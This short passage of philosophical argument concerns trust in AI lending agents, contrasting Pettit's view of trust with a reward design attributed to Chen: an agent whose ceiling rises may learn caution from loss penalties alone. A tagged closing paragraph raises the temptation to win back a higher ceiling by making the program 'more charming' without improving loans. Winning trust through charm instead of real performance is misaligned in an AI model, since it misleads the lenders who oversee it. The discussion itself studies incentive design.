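Giving an agent more permission exposes the trustor to risk, a part of Pettit's argument that Chen's reward leaves out. A lender that raises an agent's ceiling from $5,000 to $50,000 puts money at risk, as the shop owner does when she leaves her assistant with the till. If the agent can see its ceiling and its training penalises losses by their size, it may learn to take more care when the ceiling is high. However, the size of the possible loss would produce that care, and the lender's good opinion would add nothing to it.

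A lower ceiling might also hurt the pride of the program's engineers, who already want esteem. They can respond in ways that an agent can't learn from a rating, such as asking the lenders which loans went wrong. But they may be just as tempted to get the higher ceiling back by making the program more charming, so the bank should raise it again only after checking the loans.
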